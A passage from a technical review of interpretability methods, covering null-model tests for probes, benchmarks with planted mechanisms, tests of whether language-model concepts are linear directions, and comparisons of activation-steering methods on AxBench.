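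p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null networks does as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. In the first, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using activations from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer were much more accurate than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the same layer in randomly reinitialised copies. In the second, which was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

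The third task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights elsewhere. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the end, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better. The claim that the model's layers contribute to a representation of space therefore passes this control, though much of that representation was already in the embeddings.

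A low p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis used to calculate it. The paper's suggested nulls include random rotations of the activations, which preserve all distances and angles. An ordinary linear probe would score the same after a rotation, because rotating its weights to match gives the same outputs. This null can therefore test claims about individual neurons, but not whether a concept is represented as a direction.

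The wider proposal asks researchers to specify the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error D. An explanation's overall error is then

L(explanation) = average of D(network's answer, explanation's answer) over the questions

If even the best explanation has a high L, the researchers were considering the wrong kind of explanation. For example, a high error for every explanation built from directions would count against linearity. If several explanations do equally well, the researchers should report all of them. They should also state how uncertain the estimate is, which nulls it beat and whether the claim is causal. The paper exempts exploratory work and studies of what people find understandable. Outside small examples, researchers will struggle to show that no other explanation does as well, but the significance test does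 not require this.

### Systems with a planted answer

A null model can show that a method reports findings where there is nothing to find, but a method that passes this test may still give the wrong answer. To check for that, researchers build a known mechanism into a system, run the method as if they did not know the answer, and compare the result with the mechanism they built.

*The Dead Salmons* gives a small example in which a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If a researcher sets B to zero, the output is still correct, which suggests that A alone produces it. Setting A to zero suggests the same about B. A better test sets A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, which contradicts the belief that only B matters. Because the researcher knows that the network uses both A and B, the example shows that setting one of them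 to zero is an inadequate test and that the better test is adequate.

Larger versions of this test use compiled transformers. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program, such as one that counts tokens, into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers can then check whether a circuit-finding method recovers the program's steps. Compiled weights look little like trained ones, so Gupta and colleagues built their 2024 benchmark, InterpBench, by training small transformers to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components. They used interventions during training to stop the other components from affecting the output.

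The best-known test of methods on a system with a known answer comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods for studying brains to a simulation of the chip in early Atari game consoles. In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game, so a researcher might have concluded that the chip contained *Donkey Kong* transistors. But the chip's design is known, and its transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. The experiment correctly showed what each game needed but was misleading about how the chip worked. Researchers who remove parts of a language model and see which behaviours fail risk the same mistake.

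Researchers can test SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which uses exactly 20 directions for each activation, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were nearly all among the most common.

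Planted features can also test the scores that researchers use to compare SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, and added a perfect SAE and several scrambled ones as controls. One score from a standard benchmark measures how well an SAE can remove a bias from a classifier, such as a reliance on gender learned from data in which all the doctors were men. At some settings, this score tended to be lower for SAEs that matched the planted features more closely. Chanin could not check automatic interpretability this way because the planted features are random directions with no meaning to describe.

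### From built networks to trained ones

Researchers who plant an answer also choose its form. Tracr gives each variable in a program its own directions, and the artificial activations in both SAE studies are sums of directions. As with Olshausen and Field's artificial images, success on such systems gives no evidence that trained networks are linear. Compiled networks also tend to lack the duplicate routes and half-used components that make circuits hard to identify in trained networks.

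Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen TopK SAEs stayed competitive with fully trained ones on real activations, and they concluded that TopK's advantage on the artificial data came from the data being simplified. Their evidence is indirect, because it relies on the same scores they had just shown to be unreliable. But there is an independent reason to believe them. TopK fixes the number of active features, which suited the artificial data, and Lubana and colleagues' measurements suggest that this does not suit real text.

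Failures on artificial data carry over to language models somewhat better than successes do. If a method cannot find features that have the form it assumes, even when given the correct number of them, there is little reason to trust it to find features in a language model. But the failure may be due to something peculiar to the artificial data, such as features that occur independently of one another.

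Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting the answer in the task and letting the network learn its own mechanism, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their pairs of objects. They then have to check that the network learned what they intended, which is why *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends reporting the network's accuracy. Yona and Greenfeld's network labelled about 77 per cent of the pairs correctly, so it may have relied on the wrong object in some of the others.

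Board games allow a similar test, because the position on the board is known at every move. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that had learned from records of chess games. Heap and colleagues report that those SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure than SAEs trained on random networks. This comparison combines a null model with a partly known answer in a network that learned from data. Researchers know what the network might represent, but not how it should choose its next move, because the rules of chess do not determine that.

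## Testing whether concepts are straight directions

The linearity assumption contains at least four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear read-out | a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates gives the concept's value | anyone using a linear probe |
| Additive change | adding the same vector changes the concept in the same way from any starting point | anyone steering with a fixed vector |
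| One dimension | the concept varies along a single line | anyone who steers with one vector or labels SAE features one at a time |
| Universality | all of a model's concepts are like this | anyone who says an SAE has explained a whole activation |

Linear read-out and additive change are different claims, because the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, c + n and n, where c is the concept and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the text. The probe (1, −1) reads the concept perfectly, because (c + n) − n = c. But to raise c by 1 without changing n, a researcher must add (1, 0), which points 45 degrees away from the probe. Adding (1, −1) would raise c by 2 and lower n by 1.

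Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. If someone changes the units of one coordinate so that its numbers double, a steering vector's entry for that coordinate also doubles, but a probe's entry halves. The angle between the two vectors therefore depends on the units. Researchers store both as lists of the same length, and some compare them by angle or steer with a probe's weights without justifying their choice of units.

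In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They classify nearly 40 papers as relying on the hypothesis to justify a method, 11 as reporting supporting examples and 6 as reporting counterexamples. They also point out that the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are straight directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts.

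Lee and colleagues propose testing one concept at a time. The researcher names the model, the layer, the concept, a set of texts and a tolerance ε, and then asks whether any W and b satisfy

average error of (Wh + b) as a prediction of the concept ≤ ε

A linear probe tests only whether the information is linearly readable, not whether the model uses it. The probe's weight matrix W may also have several rows, so a concept can pass the test without being one-dimensional.

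### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week show how these claims come apart. Place the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday:

Monday = (1, 0), Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78), Thursday = (−0.90, 0.43), Friday = (−0.90, −0.43)

The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). If this vector meant "one day later", adding it to Thursday should give Friday. The sum is instead (−1.28, 1.22) after rounding, which is well outside the circle at radius 1.76. That point is 18 degrees from Thursday, in the direction of Wednesday, and 69 degrees from Friday. The correct step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way from the Monday step.

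This rules out "one concept, one direction" for the day of the week, because no single vector moves every day to the next. The days are still consistent with the claim that concepts lie in linear subspaces, because all seven points lie in a plane. A linear probe with two outputs can read a day's coordinates in that plane. A researcher can turn Thursday into Friday by replacing those two coordinates, or turn any day into the next by rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees. The rotation is a linear operation, but it moves each day by a different vector. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) calls such concepts linearly identifiable but not linearly traversable.

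Each point on a circle is also a sum of two straight directions, cos θ times one vector plus sin θ times another. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes the general point that concepts whose strengths are heavily correlated can produce non-linear structures. Researchers could therefore try to describe the circle as two ordinary features, and they need a rule for deciding when that is legitimate.

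### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives such a rule. It defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be split because they vary independently, but the weekday circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

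"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions that point in similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups scored for irreducibility, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

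A model might have a circle without using it, so Engels and colleagues tested two larger models on problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. On similar problems with months, Mistral solved 125 of 144 and Llama solved 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the weekday problems, although it has the circle.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues found the plane in which the starting days form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. It also usually shifted the answer more than replacing the activation along the five directions in which activations vary most. That comparison favoured the circle because the five-direction edit left the rest of the activation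 in place, where it could still carry the original day.

The circle therefore contains enough information to change the answer, but the model may not use it to calculate. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the computation.

### Seven spokes

Drawing a curve through seven points also assumes that the positions between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

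*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. The researchers then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size off the circle, in the direction that separated late times from early ones, changed it by one to two hours.

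They also moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Researchers in an earlier study had found smooth changes, but they had steered close to the output, where changing the activation affects the word probabilities almost directly. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the days formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context applied equally to all seven days.

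When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days. Each day therefore behaves rather like an ordinary linear feature, with its own direction and a strength that reflects confidence. The circle describes how the seven directions are arranged, and there is still no fixed vector for "one day later".

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are naturally discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently. They also relied partly on the idea, which needs more study, that a model is less sensitive to small changes around naturally occurring activations. Even so, their experiments show that a replacement for the linearity assumption can depend on an untested assumption of its own.

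### Onion representations in small networks

A circle still fits inside a plane, which is a linear subspace, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code in which the separate items do not have linear subspaces of their own. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running activation, to memorise and repeat up to nine random tokens. Each token was one of 30 possible tokens, and the activations had 48 to 1,024 dimensions.

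The smallest networks gave each token a direction and used its size to record the position. In a simplified version with sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence b, a, b becomes

h = 1b + 0.1a + 0.01b = 1.01b + 0.1a

The largest component is b, so the network outputs b and subtracts 1b, leaving 0.1a + 0.01b. It then outputs a, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove each layer to reach the next. The first and third tokens lie along the same line, so no linear subspace holds the third token alone.

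The researchers began by looking for linear codes. They searched for a separate subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Only when both searches failed on the smallest networks did they examine the networks' internal gates and propose the onion. To test each idea, they edited the stored sequence accordingly and measured how often the network then repeated the edited version:

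| Dimensions | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A search for linear codes may have failed only because the method was poor. To check this, Csordás and colleagues ran the same method on small networks trained without feeding each output back in as input. It succeeded, so it could find linear codes in networks of that size when they existed. They also tried reading the whole sequence from the onion networks at once, but both a linear probe and an ordinary non-linear probe failed.

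The onion edit replaces one token with another by adding the difference between their vectors, scaled for the position. This works if the researcher knows the old token and its position, even though a linear probe can't read the token.

The last two rows of the table show that a successful edit doesn't prove that a network uses the corresponding code. The onion edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time on networks that had linear codes, probably because it could approximate them closely enough. The case for an onion code in the small networks therefore depends on the linear alternatives failing as well as the onion edit succeeding.

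These results refute the strong form of the linearity assumption for neural networks in general, but they are weaker evidence about current language models. The networks were small, the task was artificial, and the items stored in an onion representation can only be read out in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which must also fit many features into limited space, but they did not test this.

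### How the Othello board became linear

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the earlier moves in a game. They reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that non-linear probes recovered the state of the board much better than linear ones.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black, white or empty to the current player's, the opponent's or empty:

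| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe on a randomly initialised network reached only 37 per cent.

A little algebra shows why the labels mattered. Let m be +1 if the current player owns a disc and −1 if the opponent does, and let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

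colour = m × p

with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and p gives their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from them, while a non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself. This also suggests where the linear probe's 75 per cent came from. Averaged over a game, slightly under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73 per cent.

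Both results were correct, but the inference from the first was wrong. A linear probe tests two assumptions together, that the network represents the concept linearly and that the researcher has described the concept in the terms the network uses. If the probe fails, the failure alone doesn't show which assumption is false. This is an instance of Duhem's problem, with the description as the auxiliary hypothesis.

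Nanda and colleagues found independent evidence for the new description by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a chosen square and checking whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the network's average errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with Li and colleagues' more complicated non-linear edit. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical probe accuracies.

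The linear representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Towards the end of a game, the network often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the probes could recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules when few squares are left.

### Why linear read-outs do not settle the question

Some researchers have tried to show that linear representation follows from a transformer's design. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, start from the fact that parts of a transformer read activations with linear maps. One is the final step that scores each possible next token. Another is the step by which attention copies information between positions. Suppose such a part reads a feature as

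output = w · h

If two texts express the same feature, they must produce the same output, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Therefore, for any text, the information that reaches the output lies along w. Saurez and colleagues call this the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem.

The theorem covers only "communicable" features, which Saurez and colleagues define as features that a linear map can recover. It shows that a linearly readable feature is readable in the same way everywhere, but it assumes linear readability and so does not show that every feature a model uses is linearly readable. It also does not establish additive change, because w is a direction for reading.

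Transformers also have parts that read activations non-linearly. A feed-forward block can combine two features into something that no weighted sum would give, such as the colour of an Othello disc. The onion networks give another reason for caution. Their output layer was also linear and could read the next token to be written, but the remaining tokens were stored in a form that linear probes could not recover.

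Saurez and colleagues' experiment fits this narrower reading. They trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, but replaced its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. In some runs, the model still arranged the numbers in a circular structure, and the probe succeeded in those runs. Components that read activations linearly may well encourage linear representations, but this experiment shows that non-linear components allow other kinds. A language model's middle layers feed both types of component.

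Saurez and colleagues also predicted that a word's own activation should point in the direction of its concept, so that "France" would align with "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, between 86 and 98 per cent of attention heads showed more alignment with the correct class than with others, depending on the subject. This supports linear read-out for countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. It is weak evidence that these concepts are one-dimensional, because days of the week arranged on a circle would also pass the test.

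### Curves in sparse autoencoders and image models

Researchers have begun to replace directions with manifolds, which here means smooth curves and surfaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as

h = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ

where each m is a point on the manifold of one active concept. If every manifold is a straight ray, this becomes the usual linear picture. The model gives up the assumption that each concept has one dimension, but it still assumes that different concepts add together and that each manifold fits inside a small linear subspace.

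An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It can use the same few directions for every point, just as two or three coordinates can describe every point on a circle, or it can give each region its own direction. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix the two inefficiently, with many overlapping features active at each point. They argue that this explains why SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, why steering with one feature often works poorly, and why single features are hard to label.

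SAEs can miss features for reasons other than curvature. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data missed most of the planted features, even though all of those features were straight directions. An SAE's failures are therefore poor evidence that the underlying concepts are curved, and researchers need to look for curves directly.

Butt and colleagues did this in FLUX.1, a family of models that generate images from text. They chose concepts with a natural order, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated images of all five stages from the same starting noise. The activations for the middle stages did not lie on the line between the two ends. Butt and colleagues then fitted a curve γ through the stages and steered by moving a distance α along it:

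change in activation = γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Here z is the activation's current position on the curve. If γ is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the change is always αw, which is ordinary steering. The straight direction is therefore a special case that the data could have favoured.

Curved steering did better than straight steering on every measure. On the fastest version of the model, a score for how well changes in the image match changes in the text rose from 0.108 to 0.170. A measure of how far the images depart from a reference set, where lower is better, fell from 47.9 to 28.6. A curve can always fit known points at least as closely as a line, so a stronger test left out the later stages during fitting. The curve recovered those stages better than the line did.

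The Othello episode suggests another possible explanation, that the path bends because the five prompts vary more than age. Words such as "preteen" and "elderly" also bring in clothes, settings and much else. The result counts against steering between these descriptions with a fixed vector, but it doesn't show that the model has no straight direction for age itself.

Whether a concept counts as linear can also depend on what the model does with it. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) discusses evidence that language models place numbers on curved manifolds but compare them using linear directions. It proposes that the model may need only a straight projection to tell which number is larger, while the remaining dimensions help it tell individual numbers apart. If so, a researcher who tested only comparisons would find a line and miss the curved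 structure that helps the model identify numbers.

### Is there a non-linear variable in a language model?

Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They use "causal variable" to mean something the model uses to produce its output. Their claim still appears to hold in December 2026 if "non-linear" means that no linear subspace isolates the variable. If it only means "more than one-dimensional", the circle that represents weekdays is a counterexample.

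The nearest candidates fall short. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a non-linear edit changed refusal behaviour more effectively than linear edits, but a more flexible edit could do this even if the model represented refusal linearly. Lee and colleagues describe findings that a linear map can turn the activation for a country into the activation for its capital, but fails to do the same for a company and its chief executive, although models can state both kinds of fact accurately. Failing to find a linear map does not show what the model uses instead.

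Linear maps seem to work best for relations whose terms often appear together in the training data. That fits *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, which treats linearity as a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law.

The lack of an example is weak evidence that none exists, because most researchers search with tools that can find only linear variables. Unrestricted non-linear tools don't solve this problem, because "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" shows that they can find almost any variable in any network. Csordás and colleagues' experiments suggest three requirements for a convincing example. First, a linear search would have to fail on the language model but succeed on a comparable network known to have a linear code. Second, a specific non-linear rule, fixed in advance, would have to predict the effects of edits on new inputs.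 Third, researchers would have to try other descriptions of the concept, in case one of them made the variable linear, as "mine" and "yours" did for the Othello board.

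## Testing position invariance and single-step edits in steering

Until recently, researchers tested position invariance and single-step edits far less than linearity. Interest in both grew in 2026, after steering did badly on AxBench, the benchmark Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025.

### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench pairs an ordinary question with an unrelated concept and checks whether a method can work the concept into the answer. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the question is how to take care of a wooden table and the concept is numbers and their formatting. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the question (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

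score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. If a stronger edit raises C from 1 to 2 but lowers I and F from 2 to 1, the overall score falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Most steering methods face this trade-off, so increasing the strength doesn't fix their low scores.

None of the three ratings measures accuracy. One steered answer about why city lights hide the stars mentioned 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in damages, and it scored 1.2. The prompted answer contained no such figures and scored 0.

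On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075, a difference-of-means vector 0.322 and an SAE direction 0.191. Prompting had some advantage because a stronger language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept. The gap was still surprising, since steering can change activations directly, while a prompt can change them only through the text.

### Replacing the vector with a learned flow

Jin and colleagues blamed the gap mainly on the assumptions that most steering methods share. To test this, they built a working version of their general edit, called a flow. Its rule for the next move is a small network about the size of one extra transformer layer. At each step, it reads a description of the concept, takes in information from earlier tokens and works out the next move for each token. The language model itself stays frozen. The network learned from answers expressing nearly 16,000 concepts, and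 Jin and colleagues then tested it on 100 new ones:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, three steps | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

HyperSteer uses a large network to produce one steering vector for each concept and prompt. The scores for HyperSteer and prompting come from earlier papers, which used a different sample of concepts. This difference is unlikely to explain the flow's lead on the smaller model. When Jin and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 concepts from a pool of 500, 95 per cent of the flow's average scores fell within 0.038 of its average for the whole pool. The flow's lead of 0.022 on the larger model is within that margin and could be due to chance.

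Two other results count against the diagnosis. The flow makes none of the three assumptions, but it still lost to prompting when it learned from only 1,900 concepts. It overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, so dropping the assumptions was not enough by itself. HyperSteer keeps two of the assumptions, because it adds the same vector to every token in a single step, but it slightly beat prompting on both models (0.742 to 0.731 and 1.091 to 1.075) on concepts it had seen in training.

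### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method and measure the effect. These are some of Jin and colleagues' results on the 2B model:

| Version of the flow | Score on new concepts |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Three steps (default) | 1.015 |
| Four steps | 0.981 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| Three steps, no self-attention | 0.969 |

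The flow beats prompting's 0.762 with a single adaptive step. Going from one step to three adds another 0.178, which is far too much to be sampling error. But three steps also pass the activation through the network three times, which effectively makes the network deeper, so the gain could come from the extra depth rather than from taking several steps. To tell which, Jin and colleagues would need to test a one-step edit with an equally deep network. They tried stacking extra blocks only in the three-step version, where it made no clear difference.

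The path itself may also not matter, because the language model passes only the final edited activation to the next layer, not the intermediate ones. A single jump to the same endpoint would have exactly the same effect, so a flexible enough one-step rule could compute the same complicated edit as several steps.

This weakens the conclusion that Jin and colleagues draw from the shape of the paths. They found that paths for different concepts start in a shared direction and then bend towards separate regions. Late steps pointed in similar directions (cosines above 0.7), but early and late steps did not (below 0.25). The training loss may have caused part of the bend, because it penalizes similar moves for different concepts at the final step but not at earlier steps. The bend shows how this network reaches its answer, but it gives little evidence about the shape of the model's own activation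 space.

The drop of 0.046 without self-attention measures only the value of context from other positions. It doesn't test position invariance, because each token's edit still depends on that token's own activation, so the edits still differ. The drop is also about the size of the unexplained dip at four steps, and differences between training runs could account for much of it.

Comparing the edits at different tokens gives more direct evidence about position. Their average cosine similarity was 0.294, whereas a constant vector would give 1. The learned edit varies a great deal from token to token, though neighbouring tokens get more similar edits. This variation may not help, because many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output, and a flexible network may vary its edits in ways that make no difference. Researchers could check by replacing each token's edit with the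 average edit for that answer and rescoring the answers.

### What a prompt does at each token

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte took prompting as their model of successful steering and measured its effect on the network's activations. They first generated an answer using a prompt that asked for a trait, such as sycophancy. They then ran the model on that answer twice, once after the steering prompt and once after the plain question, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference d(i) is what the steering prompt contributed at token i.

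A constant steering vector can reproduce these differences under two assumptions:

- **One direction:** every d(i) is a multiple of the same vector, so d(i) = c(i)z.
- **Equal size:** every d(i) has the same length.

Strictly, the differences must also all point in the same direction along z. The second assumption clearly failed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the prompt changed activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The strong changes tended to occur at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become sycophantic or not.

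Heyman and Vandeputte kept the single direction and let its strength vary:

c(i) = ReLU(w · h(i) + b)

Here h(i) is the token's activation, and w and b are learned. They call this a prompt steering replacement. They compared it with a constant vector, editing either one layer or all layers:

| Test | Constant, one layer | Varying, one layer | Constant, all layers | Varying, all layers | Prompting |
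|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, Llama-3.2-3B (0 to 100) | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | – |
| Format instructions followed, Gemma-2-2B | 10.7% | 54.9% | 36.9% | 68.7% | 66.8% |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.783 | 0.871 | 0.731 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 1.053 | 1.120 | 1.075 |

Methods are compared on trait scores at the same level of coherence. The edits were trained to reproduce the activations that a prompt produces for traits and AxBench, and to make the prompted answer more likely for format instructions.

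Varying the strength made the biggest difference on format instructions, such as a request for an answer in two sections. When steered at one layer with a constant vector, the model followed 10.7 per cent of these instructions, compared with 10.6 per cent without steering. Varying the strength probably matters more here because the model must act on format instructions at particular places in the text, whereas a trait or topic can appear almost anywhere. The one-direction assumption also seems to fail here, since for several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the gap between the edited activations and the prompted ones.

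A constant edit can still succeed even though a prompt's effect varies across positions. At the edited layer, single-layer methods left activations further from the prompted ones than no edit did. In later layers the activations came closer, and the effect of the constant edit began to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern. The model seems to redistribute the edit across positions. Position invariance is therefore false as a description of what a prompt does, but a researcher who only wants to change the output may lose little by assuming it.

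### The rival diagnosis

Steering may have lost because researchers estimated the vector badly. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, argue that a difference of means also captures other differences between the examples, including topic, style and length. Adding the vector then pushes the model towards those differences as well as the concept.

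Their method, contrastive covariance steering, keeps one fixed direction at one layer. It starts with the average activation for the target concept, μ(target), and subtracts the average over all the concepts, μ(all). It then keeps only the part of this difference that lies in directions where the target's activations spread out more than those of other concepts. With S for the spread of a set of activations around the common average, and r for a weight, the method computes

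A = S(target) − r × average of S(other concepts)

It finds the k directions along which A is largest and projects the difference onto them:

v = P(μ(target) − μ(all))

where P is the projection. A direction such as "about cooking", along which many concepts vary, gets a low value in A and largely drops out of v.

The researchers tested this by deliberately confounding concept with topic. They built training sets for ten concepts, with about 90 per cent of the examples coming from one group of topics. The unprojected vector then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell by 46 per cent. For the projected vector, the cosine was 0.071 and the drop was 12 per cent.

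In the main AxBench comparison, on three models, the new vector scored 75 to 151 per cent higher than a difference of means. Prompting scored higher still on all three, for instance 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, with only one plain instruction to focus on the concept. But the new vector beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Raters who did not know which method produced each answer ranked the steering methods they saw in the same order as the language model that did the scoring.

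Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r separately for each concept, which accounts for part of the gain. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means scored 0.48, while the new vector scored 0.70 with fixed settings and 0.84 with tuned ones.

The edit is not fully position-invariant either, because its size depends on the length of each token's activation:

h(i) → h(i) + α |h(i)| v

with v scaled to unit length. A token whose activation is twice as long gets an edit twice as large. This relaxes the equal-size assumption but keeps the same direction everywhere. The difference-of-means baseline used the same scaling, so the scaling cannot explain why the new vector did better. Nobody has checked whether activations are longest at the tokens where prompts have their strongest effects.

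### How much each change is worth

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. A difference-of-means vector on Gemma-2-9B scores 0.322 in AxBench's own results and 0.48 in those of Xenos and colleagues, who used another judge, fewer concepts, a neighbouring layer and a different rule for the edit's size. That difference of 0.16 is larger than some of the effects in dispute. Comparisons within a paper are safer, although most of them still change more than one thing:

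| Change | AxBench score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| One step to three (Jin and colleagues, 2B) | 0.837 to 1.015 | the network became deeper in effect |
| Removing context from other tokens (Jin and colleagues, 2B) | 1.015 to 0.969 | part of the network disappeared |
| Constant to varying strength, one layer (*Steer Like the LLM*, 9B) | 0.903 to 0.900 | the edit gained a few parameters |
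| One layer to all layers, constant strength (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2B) | 0.311 to 0.783 | the edit gained a vector for every layer |
| Difference of means to a projected vector (Xenos and colleagues, 9B) | 0.48 to 0.84 | two more settings to tune for each concept |

Heyman and Vandeputte give the fullest set of such comparisons. They tested constant and varying strength on AxBench with two models, two training objectives, and edits to either one layer or all layers. Varying the strength helped in six of eight comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.04 across all eight. Editing every layer instead of one helped in all eight comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.25.

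Their results also support the rival diagnosis. On Gemma-2-9B, a difference of means scored 0.322 and prompting scored 1.075. A constant vector at the same layer, trained to reproduce prompted activations, scored 0.903. This closed more than three quarters of the gap while keeping both position invariance and the single-step edit. On Gemma-2-2B, the better of two training objectives raised a constant vector's score from 0.178 to 0.504, closing more than half of the gap to prompting.

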